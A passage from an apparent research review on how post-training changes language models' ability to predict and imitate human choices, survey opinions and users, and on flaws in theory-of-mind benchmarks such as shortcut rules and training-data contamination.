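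A uniform bias toward acceptance does not easily explain a negative correlation. It would raise every forecast but leave the offers in the same order of acceptability, which would rarely turn a positive correlation negative. If rewards did cause the change, they must have favored acceptance for some offers and refusal for others.

The format of the prompt does not explain the result. In the main comparison, each model got its usual format, plain text for base models and a chat format for post-trained ones. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both got plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on. They also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across the ten rewordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts that gave usable data. However, the base models depended on the prompt ending in a half-finished line of code with a slot for the decision.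 With looser endings such as "Answer:", the share of probability they put on the permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

The ten-to-one ratio is partly due to the filters. Shapira and colleagues dropped a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. Without filters, the base models still lead by 380 to 100, or nearly four to one. The reported odds against a chance result, beyond 10⁴⁰ to 1, were also calculated as if the comparisons were independent, which they are not. Qwen models make up 32 of the 120 pairs, and three CodeLlama instruct models each appear twice, against different base models, so not every pair is truly matched. None of this casts doubt on the direction of the result, which was consistent across the model families.

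The base models weren't especially good either. Across all four games, only four pairs contained a model with a correlation of 0.5 or more. The human players also all faced language models, whose moves may differ from a person's. In three of the games the opponent appeared under an ordinary name such as Alice, and in the matrix games the players knew it might be artificial.

### Where the post-trained models win

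Shapira and colleagues tested the models on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once. The post-trained models beat the base models at predicting the players' choices by 4.1 to 1, and won in each of the 12 types of game. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 against an 80% chance of $7, with a small payment otherwise, they won by 2.2 to 1. They also led in the first rounds of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, before the players had any history with each other. From the second round on, the base models led by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 31 to 8 in persuasion and 56 to 1 in negotiation.

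Shapira and colleagues attribute this to normative bias, a shift from predicting what people do toward predicting what they should do. The shift improves predictions of simple decisions with no history, where people come fairly close to what theory recommends, but worsens them over several rounds, when people bluff, bear grudges and repay favors. Because tuning improves some predictions, general damage to the models is a less likely explanation.

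As evidence, the researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with this equilibrium at 0.62. The average correlation was 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'.

This account fits the overall pattern, but it uses "normative" in two senses. Raters presumably favor cooperative and fair answers, while players in a Nash equilibrium each pursue their own payoff. The two senses conflict in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is the fair choice but the equilibrium is mutual betrayal. A model biased by raters' approval should overestimate how often people cooperate, while one biased toward textbook game theory should overestimate how often they betray each other. Evidence that post-trained models lean toward equilibrium therefore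 doesn't support the claim that raters' approval caused the change, and may count against it.

Training on mathematics is a more plausible source of textbook answers. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 language models and 360 people choose between gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximizes its expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for chat models and 0.14 for people. The figure for people was probably so low because the researchers picked gambles on which people depart from that standard. No leading model chose much as people did, but chat models came a little closer than reasoning models. Comparisons between open models suggested that the main difference between the two kinds was training in mathematical reasoning.

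Ge and colleagues also tested the Olmo 3 checkpoints and found no systematic effect of either DPO or RLVR. They suggest that reasoning and chat models diverge mainly during SFT. This fits poorly with the tilt argument, which implies that the harm should appear in the stages that use rewards or preferences. But the study tested the models' own choices, not their predictions of what others would choose. It also included no base models, so it could not measure what SFT had changed.

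The evidence for the reversals is uneven. In the first rounds, only the bargaining result is statistically clear, and the leads in persuasion and negotiation are small enough to be chance. The one-shot reversal is weak evidence until someone resolves an inconsistency in the paper by Shapira and colleagues. Its appendix lists every model's correlation with human choices in the one-shot games, and all of them lie between −0.13 and 0.16. The paper counts a pair only if at least one of its models reaches 0.3, so no pair should have qualified, yet it reports 71. Either the listed correlations or the reported count must be wrong.

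The lottery figures don't have this problem, but they suggest a different explanation. Among the Qwen pairs that pass the filter, the base model is ahead in 19, behind in 7 and tied in 3. These base models were often already good at the task. Qwen2-72B had a correlation of 0.81 with people's choices, which fell to 0.72 after post-training. Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.19 and rose to 0.67. So post-training may have helped mostly where the base model had failed to interpret the question, and made predictions slightly worse elsewhere. A bias toward how people should choose would not obviously produce that split.

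The repeated-game results also have a simpler possible explanation. Base models are trained to continue text, which makes them good at extending a pattern in a player's earlier moves. Post-training may weaken this ability, whether or not it also makes the model's predictions more idealistic. The base models' advantage would then appear as soon as there was a history to extend, and it did appear from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from modeling the opponent, from using the history or from the novelty of long games. One test would be to replace a player's history with another player's. If the base models lost most of their lead, that would indicate that they had been tracking the individual.

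The two studies seem to disagree about gambles, since Binz and colleagues found that tuning worsened predictions in every domain, including choices under risk. Differences in scoring may explain some of this. Suppose that 60%, 50% and 40% of people choose the first option in three lotteries, and a model predicts 95%, 50% and 5%. Its predictions have a correlation of 1 with people's choices, but their average log loss is 1.05, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time. An overconfident model can therefore outperform another model on lotteries under the correlation measure used by Shapira and colleagues, yet do worse than that same model under the log loss used for Psych-201.

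The evidence supports a limited version of the normative account. Post-training changes which behavior a model expects, and it harms the model's predictions most when a person's next move depends on a history. It is unclear whether the change is toward what raters approve of, toward textbook answers, or away from the person's own record.

### From participants to users

As in the airport example, a model can forecast what people will choose without inferring what they believe or want. Oh and Gobet similarly argue that models like Centaur predict choices without proposing a mechanism that produces them. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this kind of account "explanation from the outside".

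In some Psych-201 experiments, participants reason about other people's minds, for example by interpreting indirect remarks or judging another player's intentions. But a model scores well by matching the participants' answers, whether or not those answers are right. A model that understood a remark better than the participants did would lose points for it, so a lower score on these experiments could be a sign of better understanding.

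The repeated games are closer to user modeling because a good forecast takes into account what this particular person has done so far. An assistant in a long conversation faces a similar task. Post-training hurt predictions most in these games, which is the best reason in either study to think that the loss could matter to users. The comparison is limited, though, because a player deciding whether to trust a seller is not asking the model for help.

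It is also debatable whether an assistant should be humanlike. People misjudge probabilities, hold on to bad bets and mistake "seaplane" for a made-up word. Developers have good reason to train such errors out of a system that gives advice about money or medicine.

But one can predict an error without making it. A math tutor knows that many pupils will add the denominators when they add two fractions, and plans the lesson around that mistake. An assistant that expected everyone to reason correctly would be a worse tutor, and it would not warn the traveler. The objection therefore justifies changing how the model itself answers, but not making it worse at predicting how people will answer.

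Neither study cleanly separates what a model knows about people from how it interprets the task. In Psych-201, the model has to fill in the participant's response after "You press". A post-trained model may treat this as a question to itself and give the correct answer, even if it could have said that many people would get it wrong. Its low score would then reflect how it interpreted the task, not what it knows about people.

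Shapira and colleagues have some evidence against this reading. One of their prompts told the models to predict what a participant had decided, and the base models still won by 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation. Another cast the model as an outside observer, and the base models won by 92 to 5. Telling the post-trained models to forecast, at least in these words, did not close the gap. But the models had no chance to reason before committing to a decision, and neither did the models scored on Psych-201. A person who had to predict a stranger's choice without time to think might also fall back on what they would do themselves.

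## Speaking as a person and describing people

The studies of Psych-201 and the repeated games both scored the probability a model gave to one person's next response. A model could do badly on that measure and still be able to state that 60% of people would take an offer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls these two tasks emulation and estimation. In emulation, the model answers as one member of a population, and the researchers collect many answers to see how they are distributed. In estimation, the model states the distribution itself.

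### One model, two scores

Suppose 70% of people would answer yes to a question and 30% would answer no. A good emulator says yes in about 70 of 100 separate runs, while a good estimator only has to write "70% yes, 30% no" once. A common measure of error for both tasks is the total variation distance,

½ × Σ |share of people who give answer a − share the model gives to a|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers. A model that says yes in all 100 runs has an error of 0.30 as an emulator, but the same model could write down the right percentages and have an error of 0 as an estimator.

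Training that makes a model settle on one reply will damage emulation, because an emulator has to keep its probability spread over different answers. The same training may not harm estimation, because an estimator can put almost all its probability on one piece of text as long as the percentages in that text are right.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found an extreme case in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%, but the prompt already contained those numbers.

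Their test on real opinions is more informative. They took 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46. Asking the model once for the distribution of answers, without describing anyone, gave an error of 0.22. When the team repeated some of the questions 50 times with the same description, the model gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. The six attributes describe a group whose members would disagree, though one person might well be that consistent.

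Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, does not solve the problem. Temperature divides the gap between the log-probabilities of two answers. That gap exceeded 14 on some of the artificial targets, which means odds of more than a million to one. Reducing those odds to 70:30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2.

Base models did this better than instruct models, though not well. Across five artificial targets, the average error was 0.19 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for the instruct version. From base to instruct, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model and from 0.20 to 0.54 in a Qwen model.

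### Fifty-nine questions about the economy

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested both tasks on three matched pairs, using 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. They compared the models with the American public as a whole and with six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, people with high incomes, and Protestants.

For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, without seeing the answer options. Another language model then assigned each reply to one of the four options. The base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had just described themselves as, for example, a Democrat. The post-trained models were instructed to answer as a person with that attribute. For estimation, both kinds of model saw the options and gave a percentage for each.

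The table gives the error as a Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of places the model's answers would have to move along the ordered options to match people's. If half of the answers were one option off and the rest matched, the error would be 0.5.

| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
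| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base model emulated better than the post-trained model in all three pairs and for every group. Two of the three post-trained models did worse than picking uniformly at random among the four options, which would have scored 0.582.

The advantage in estimation is less consistent. In the smallest pair, with 7 billion parameters, the two versions were level on average, and both did slightly worse than an even spread. Post-training cut the model's error for the general public from 0.529 to 0.351, but raised it from 0.582 to 0.760 for the very conservative and from 0.795 to 0.866 for the very liberal. Post-training did not simply leave this model with a sound knowledge of people's opinions and a poor ability to imitate them.

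The prompts may explain part of both results. Base models have rarely had to complete a table of percentages, so some of the post-trained models' lead in estimation could come from understanding the request better. In the emulation test, the judging model could not match 13% to 21% of the base models' replies to any answer option, and the researchers excluded them. If those replies differed from the rest, the base models' scores are somewhat too high. But the base models also did better at every size in a separate test on Qwen3 models that read the probabilities of the answer letters directly.

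### Groups drawn too close together or too far apart

A model can match each group fairly well and still misjudge how the groups differ. Grief-Albert and colleagues therefore measured the distance between each pair of the six groups, in both the models' answers and people's. The distances were about 70% as large in the base models' answers as in people's, and roughly twice as large in the post-trained models' answers.

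The base models also ranked the distances between groups more accurately, in that groups far apart in reality tended to be far apart in the models' answers. The rank correlation with the human data was 0.75 for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 0.54 for the post-trained version. In the largest Olmo pair, however, it was 0.61 for the base model and 0.59 for the post-trained one, so post-training enlarged the differences but barely changed their order. These correlations rest on only 15 pairs of groups, and some of the groups overlap, since many very liberal people are Democrats.

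*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found a similar exaggeration in personality. Among eight post-trained models, those that stuck most closely to an assigned character exaggerated differences in traits far beyond those between people, and larger Qwen3 models did this more than smaller ones. The study excluded base models on the grounds that they cannot reliably follow an instruction to play someone, so it does not show how much of the problem comes from post-training. Interview transcripts like those in the Pew study are one way to test base models despite this limitation.

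For an ordinary assistant, estimation matters more than emulation. The traveler's assistant has to work out what she believes about her flight, but it never has to write her messages. Taken alone, the loss in emulation is therefore weak evidence of how well a model understands its user. The exaggeration is more worrying, because an assistant that learns its user's party or religion could assume too much about that user's views. However, the Pew study shows this exaggeration in models' imitations of groups, not in their treatment of individual users.

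### Playing the user

Emulation matters when developers need a user simulator, a model that plays the human side of a conversation to test or train an assistant. They usually instruct an assistant model to act as the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can work poorly. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked for help. A user who wanted to know the answer would not supply it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, did so in about 61% of conversations. It also almost never ended a conversation when the real user had.

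Naous and colleagues then trained Llama models on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to produce the user's messages instead of the assistant's, given a short summary of what the user wanted. They did this once starting from base models and once from instruct models.

The simulators that started from base models did better on most measures than those that started from instruct models. A program that detects AI-written text rated messages from the 8-billion-parameter simulators 80% likely to be human on average when the simulator started from a base model, and 57% when it started from an instruct model. Real users' messages averaged 90%. The simulators that started from base models also wrote more varied opening messages and timed the ends of conversations better, while those that started from instruct models were slightly better at keeping to the user's role and purpose. The larger simulator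 predicted real users' messages better than the smaller one when both started from base models, but worse when both started from instruct models.

Before this training, the instruct models were better predictors. On conversations that none of the simulators had trained on, the 8-billion-parameter instruct model had a perplexity of 36.3 on the users' messages, compared with 40.9 for the base model. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better.) The gap was wider at 1 billion parameters, where the instruct model had a perplexity of 20.8 and the base model 53.5. This is probably because the instruct models had already been trained on the chat format. Once the base models had learned it too, their closeness to ordinary human writing probably gave them the advantage.

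*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared real users with 24 simulators, including base models without any such training. A language model described the user's behavior in each conversation, such as how terse they were or how fully they specified a request. The team grouped similar descriptions and measured how much the distribution of real users across the groups differed from that of simulated users. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the closest matches on coding tasks, but it still failed to reproduce the curt, commanding manner of many real users and added greetings and thanks.

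Mehri and colleagues compared only one base model with its post-trained version, Qwen3.5-4B, and only on writing tasks. The base model's divergence from real users was 0.557, and the post-trained model's was 0.609. Two sets of real users differed by 0.020, so the base model closed about 9% of the gap between the post-trained model and that baseline. Several larger post-trained models diverged less than either. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and it suggests that undoing post-training would leave most of the gap.

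### Getting the lost ability back

In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained simulators of individual people. Volunteers held long role-playing conversations with a chatbot, and the team fine-tuned a separate model on each person's messages. To test a simulator, they showed a judge model a real message from that person and a simulated one for the same point in the conversation, and asked which was human. If the judge cannot tell the two apart, it picks the simulated message half of the time.

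Without fine-tuning, the instruct models never fooled the judge in the comparison of starting points, which covered two of the volunteers. The next table shows results from two judges after fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

| Model and starting point | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, base | 0.431 | 0.475 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, instruct | 0.425 | 0.425 |
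| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | 0.363 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, instruct | 0.467 | 0.551 |

Starting from the instruct model worked about as well as starting from the base model at the small size, and better at the large size. Each figure is based on about 80 decisions, so differences of this size could be chance, and the safe conclusion is that starting from a post-trained model did no visible harm. Training on fewer than 900 messages per person took the post-trained model from never fooling the judge to fooling it about half of the time. So little data probably would not have restored the ability to write like a person if post-training had destroyed it.

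This seems to conflict with the result from Naous and colleagues, whose instruct-based simulators lagged behind after hundreds of thousands of conversations, but the tasks differ. Imitating one person requires only a narrow range of messages, and a judge who sees one message at a time cannot tell whether the range is too narrow. A simulator of users in general has to cover every kind of message they send, and its perplexity rises for each kind it neglects. The models also come from different companies and generations. Zhu and colleagues show that a post-trained model can recover one person's manner, which is a weaker result than reproducing the variation across a population.

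Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can also restore spread. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) sorted replies to people seeking advice on Reddit into five approaches, such as supportive, challenging and neutrally practical. They measured spread as the effective number of approaches, which is 1 if every reply takes the same approach and 5 if all five are equally common. Olmo 3 7B Instruct scored 2.33, while human replies scored 4.08. Fine-tuning the model on human replies raised its score to between 4.08 and 4.40.

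In a blinded comparison, people with experience of giving advice ranked the fine-tuned models above the original only about a quarter of the time. Much of the challenge that fine-tuning added was merely cynical. Developers who train on human approval therefore have a reason to keep the narrower model, even though the wider range is achievable.

### Where the variety goes

Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT narrowed the model's answers more than DPO did in both the Think and Instruct lines of Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, restored 4% of the base model's diversity in Think and removed another 5% in Instruct. The final Think model kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the final Instruct model kept 34%.

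The answers in Think's SFT data came from two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues blame this for the steep drop at that stage. Instruct's SFT started from the narrowed Think checkpoint but used answers from a wider set of sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of what Think had lost.

The team also examined models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO. These kept 93% of the diversity on average, even though the training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training must therefore have stopped far short of its theoretical end point. The greater variety came with lower quality, as these models solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for the finished Instruct model.

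Losing diversity isn't always harmful. On one coding test, more than 90% of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing. A loss can't be justified that way when the answers are opinions, and the Think line lost 78% of its diversity on prompts about contested topics. Even there, the measure shows only how much the answers vary, not whose views have disappeared.

Other studies of checkpoints also found that several stages contribute. In Olmo 2, an earlier family, Jang and colleagues found that the error in drawing from a stated distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. More training alone does not have this effect, since a Qwen model drew slightly more accurately than its base after extensive further pretraining, largely on code. In the advice study by Kumar and colleagues, the share of supportive replies from Olmo 3 7B rose from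 27% to 70% after SFT and 78% after DPO, then fell to 74% in the final model.

The large drops at SFT, which uses no ratings, are evidence that raters' approval is not the main cause. The example answers used in SFT may still reflect someone's taste, since the developers chose them and the models that wrote them had themselves been preference-tuned.

### Less variety, or a character in between

Grief-Albert and colleagues consider two explanations for the loss in emulation. The simpler one is that post-training lowers entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, so the model gives a narrower range of answers whatever role it is playing.

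The other explanation draws on *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters because predicting human writing requires it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A base model that continues an interview with a Democrat simulates the Democrat directly. A post-trained model may instead simulate the Assistant doing an impression of a Democrat, and one character's impressions will vary less than many separately simulated characters would.

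Marks and colleagues cite research that found a direction in models' internal activity, called the Assistant Axis, that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end made it respond as if it were not an AI. The same axis exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters, which suggests that post-training selected a representation that already existed. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the account explains.

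Some findings fit the entropy explanation better. Jang and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and heads in 85% when asked to flip a coin. These tasks don't involve imitating anyone, so the Assistant can't be interfering with an imitation. A defender of the other view could reply that a single character has favorite numbers, as people do.

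When language models simulate users, they sometimes slip into acting like the Assistant. A model that had only become less varied might ask the same question in the same words each time, but it would have no particular reason to answer its own question. Lower entropy also wouldn't explain why simulators trained from instruct models still wrote in a style that a detector associates with AI.

The doubled differences between groups fit either account. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans choose the first of two answers, a difference of 20 points. A model that always gives each group's majority answer would show a difference of 100 points, even without any stereotype of the groups. In the persona account, the Assistant would have to be caricaturing the groups, because if its own opinions were influencing the impressions, the groups would look more alike.

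Low entropy explains why a model's ability to make estimates might survive tuning, but not why its estimates would get better. The improvement is easier to explain if the model is playing an Assistant who tries to answer factual questions accurately. However, practice at following instructions could produce the same improvement without any such character.

Researchers could separate the explanations by rescaling the probabilities a post-trained model gives to the survey options, choosing the scaling factor on half of the questions and measuring the error on the other half. If lower entropy is the whole problem, the error should fall to about the base model's level. Rescaling can undo sharpening but not a shift toward different answers, so any large remaining error would mean that the model favors the wrong answers. That would rule out lower entropy as the whole explanation, but it would not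 prove that an Assistant was responsible.

A more direct test would steer a post-trained model along the axis, away from the Assistant, while it answers as a survey participant. The control should be the same model made equally random in some other way, because steering might help just by adding variety. If only the steered model's answers moved closer to those of the real groups, that would considerably strengthen the persona account.

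The Olmo 3 checkpoints offer a third test. After SFT, the Think and Instruct models have both learned to be assistants, but Think has lost much more of the base model's diversity. If losing entropy makes models worse at emulating people, Think should do clearly worse than Instruct at that stage, but if learning to be the Assistant is the cause, the two should do about equally badly. Both checkpoints and the Pew questions are public.

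## What theory-of-mind tests measure, and how their scores mislead

Researchers mostly test whether a model can work out what someone believes by using short stories in which a character has a false belief, such as the one about Maxi and the chocolate. Children begin to pass such tests at about age four, as Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser note in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). Understanding beliefs is one of seven parts of theory of mind in the taxonomy they use, which also includes understanding desires, emotions and sarcasm.

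### Why a false-belief test needs true beliefs

In a typical story from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back and wants to read. The model's input ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the correct next word is "box".

In the true-belief control, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves, so the right ending is "basket". Because Sean leaves and comes back in both versions, a model can't tell them apart from his leaving alone.

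Without true-belief stories as a control, a model could get a perfect score by always naming the place where the object started. That strategy fails on every true-belief story, so it scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief stories, no better than chance. Always naming the object's actual location also scores 50%, because it is right only for the true-belief stories.

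Trott and colleagues made 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios, or 192 passages. Four features vary independently:

- whether the character knows that the object has moved
- which location the passage mentions first
- which location it mentions most recently
- whether the last sentence describes a belief ("Sean thinks the book is in the") or an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the").

Each passage mentions both locations twice. For every combination of the last three features, each scenario has one version in which the character knows about the move and one in which he doesn't, and the two have opposite answers. Any rule that uses only those three features will therefore get exactly half of the passages right. A model could still learn other shortcuts, such as linking a phrase like "while he is away" with the original location.

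People also make mistakes on these tests, and their measured accuracy depends on whose answers are counted. Trott and colleagues gave 1,156 people online one passage each. The 613 whose answers they kept were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a version of GPT-3. They had dropped 513 people for failing a question about where the object was at the start or the end. When they put those people back and left out only answers that named neither location, human accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. GPT-3 failed the same check on 14% of items, but its score includes those items. Comparing two models on the same passages at least avoids the need to decide which people to include.

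### Leaning toward one answer

Accuracy can also change when a model gets no better at telling the two kinds of story apart. The model's preference in each story is

log-odds = log P(original location) − log P(new location),

and accuracy depends only on whether this number is positive or negative. Suppose a base model's log-odds are 3 in false-belief stories and 1 in true-belief stories. It always prefers the original location, so it scores 50%, even though it does respond to what the character saw. If post-training lowers all the log-odds by 2, they become 1 and −1, and accuracy jumps to 100%. The difference between the two kinds of story is still 2. Only the model's lean toward the original location has changed.

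So it also helps to measure sensitivity, meaning how far the log-odds move when the character's knowledge changes. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the 192 passages to 41 open models from five families. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%. Only 14 of the 41 were reliably sensitive to what the character knew.

The same study identified the word "thinks" as one source of bias. Models were more likely to name the original location when the last sentence described what the character thinks than when it described where the character goes to look. This happened whether or not the character knew about the move, so the word made models more likely to answer correctly in false-belief stories and incorrectly in true-belief stories. The effect was stronger in larger models.

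The word "thinks" affected people's answers too, by an amount almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. But what the character knew affected people's answers considerably more than it affected any model's. Trott and colleagues suggest that the effect of "thinks" comes from ordinary usage. Saying that John thinks the wine is in the garage hints that it may not be. If writers often use the word for doubtful or mistaken beliefs, a model can learn the association from text without keeping track of what John saw.

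Models could score well on a test made up only of false-belief stories ending in "thinks" by relying on this hint. The traveler's story has the same problem. If she had opened the airline's notice, the sentence "She thinks that her flight leaves at" should end in "four". A model that answers "six" whether or not she opened the notice hasn't worked out what she believes, but only the version where she opened it would show this.

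Other details of wording can mislead a reader. A child watching puppets act out a story has to pick out what matters, but someone reading the story will assume the writer included each detail for a reason. Hu and colleagues give the example of a story about a bag of popcorn that mentions that a character cannot smell or taste what is inside. That would hardly be worth mentioning in real life, so a reader may conclude that she has to rely on the label.

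### Altered stories and shortcuts

In another standard test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. She should believe that the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted this. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often failed to account for how this changed what Sam would believe, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field.

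Natalie Shapira and colleagues reported similar failures in 2024. In one of their test stories, an engineer finds a mislabeled hard drive, and her boss tells her what it really contains. The researchers concluded that shallow rules of thumb could explain the models' apparent successes.

But an altered story can also make a model seem worse at reasoning about beliefs than it is. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find out why models failed. Often the models missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. A model with that gap could still reason well about beliefs once it knew what Sam had seen. Hu and colleagues add that people also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models did. These experiments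 used models that are now several generations old, so the results don't show what current models can do, but the method is still useful for finding out what a right or wrong answer depends on.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, checked eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts. They showed a language model a sample of questions with answers and asked it to propose simple rules that might predict the answers. They then turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A dataset failed if any rule beat the baseline by at least 20 percentage points. The baseline was random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever scored higher. A dataset also failed if surface features, such as the length of an answer option, were too closely associated with the right answer.

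OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM passed, and the other four failed. The table shows the rules that did the most damage.

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | For rooms, name the only or most prominent one; for containers, name the last one mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | Say that a person knows something if the excerpt mentions their name; reject any option containing "does not provide" | 86% where the rules apply |
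| ToMi | Name the last container if the question includes "really" or "now", and the first if it includes "beginning" | 75% |

The Hi-ToM result is the most damaging. Hi-ToM's hardest questions involve four people, such as "Where does Ann think Bob thinks Cal thinks Dee thinks the beans are?" The rule ignores everyone except Ann, yet it correctly answers 99% of third- and fourth-order questions, which have chains of three or four people.

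The high score on ToMi from naming the last container doesn't show that the belief questions have a shortcut. That rule correctly answers questions about where the apple really is, which don't test understanding of anyone's beliefs. The score is a reason to report belief questions separately from factual ones.

A model may not use a shortcut even when a test contains one. On the four failed datasets, the shortcut rules scored more than 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o cannot have been following them consistently. A model trained on similar questions is more likely to have learned the rules.

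A test can also pass the audit only in part. For *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models play characters in a conversation and write down each character's private thoughts. The right answer to each question is a character's thought at a given moment, and the wrong options are the same character's thoughts at other moments. This avoids a common giveaway, since wrong options that people write for a test tend to be shorter than the right ones. Even so, a word-overlap baseline scored between 32% and 41% on questions about beliefs, intentions and desires, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options.

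ToMATO may be biased toward post-trained models in comparisons with base models. A post-trained Llama model wrote both the conversations and the answers, and its style may be more familiar to other post-trained models than to base models.

### Test items in the training data

A model that has seen a test's items in training may remember the answers. Researchers can check a closed model for this contamination only by trying to get it to reproduce the items. Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) did this in *XToM* before translating three theory-of-mind tests from English into four other languages. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 100 times each for an example from the ToMi test and its answer. In English, 36 of GPT-4o's responses and 30 of R1's matched ToMi material. They also gave the models the opening sentence of each of 100 ToMi stories and asked for the next sentence in the dataset. GPT-4o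 produced 12 matches and R1 produced 10. Neither model produced any matches for the other two tests, FANToM and NegotiationToM, in any of the five languages.

ToMi's stories all come from templates, so some of the matches may show only that the models had learned the templates. The other tests produced no matches but may still have been in the training data, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Both models are post-trained, so the matches don't show whether they were trained on ToMi during pretraining or later. Researchers could learn more by giving the story openings to a public base model and its post-trained version.

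Developers try to remove test items from their training data, usually by searching for long stretches of matching text. Such a search misses paraphrases. If someone changed the names, the book and the two containers in Sean's story and reworded the rest, the puzzle would be the same, but a filter looking for 13 matching words in a row would probably miss it.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in Olmo 3's training data. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data for items equivalent to those in four coding and reasoning benchmarks. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in one coding benchmark and for 76% of the problems in another. No filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents, and all the filters together removed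 at most 11%.

They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. The base model never trained on that data, so comparing the two models on ZebraLogic would have been biased in favor of the post-trained one.

Training on reworded test items can raise a model's score even on test questions that were not reworded for training. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by reworded items from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. On the other half of MuSR, the models that had seen the reworded items scored 10 to 11 points higher than those that hadn't. Most of the gains in their experiments did not carry over to related benchmarks, although Olmo 3 scored so close to chance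 on the benchmark paired with MuSR that a gain would have been hard to detect.

The study did not look for copies of false-belief tests, so it doesn't show how many Olmo 3 trained on. The Sally-Anne story and its variants are so well known that any large body of text probably contains some of them. Trott and colleagues wrote their 192 passages from scratch so that GPT-3 could not have seen them, but they then made the passages public, so models trained later may have seen them.

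Closed models raise a further problem, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". If a developer keeps updating a model on the questions it got wrong, its failures will disappear one by one even if its way of answering stays the same. Hu and colleagues compare this to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table and adds an entry each time it gets one wrong. Open checkpoints avoid the problem because they stay fixed after release.

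### What training on the tests teaches

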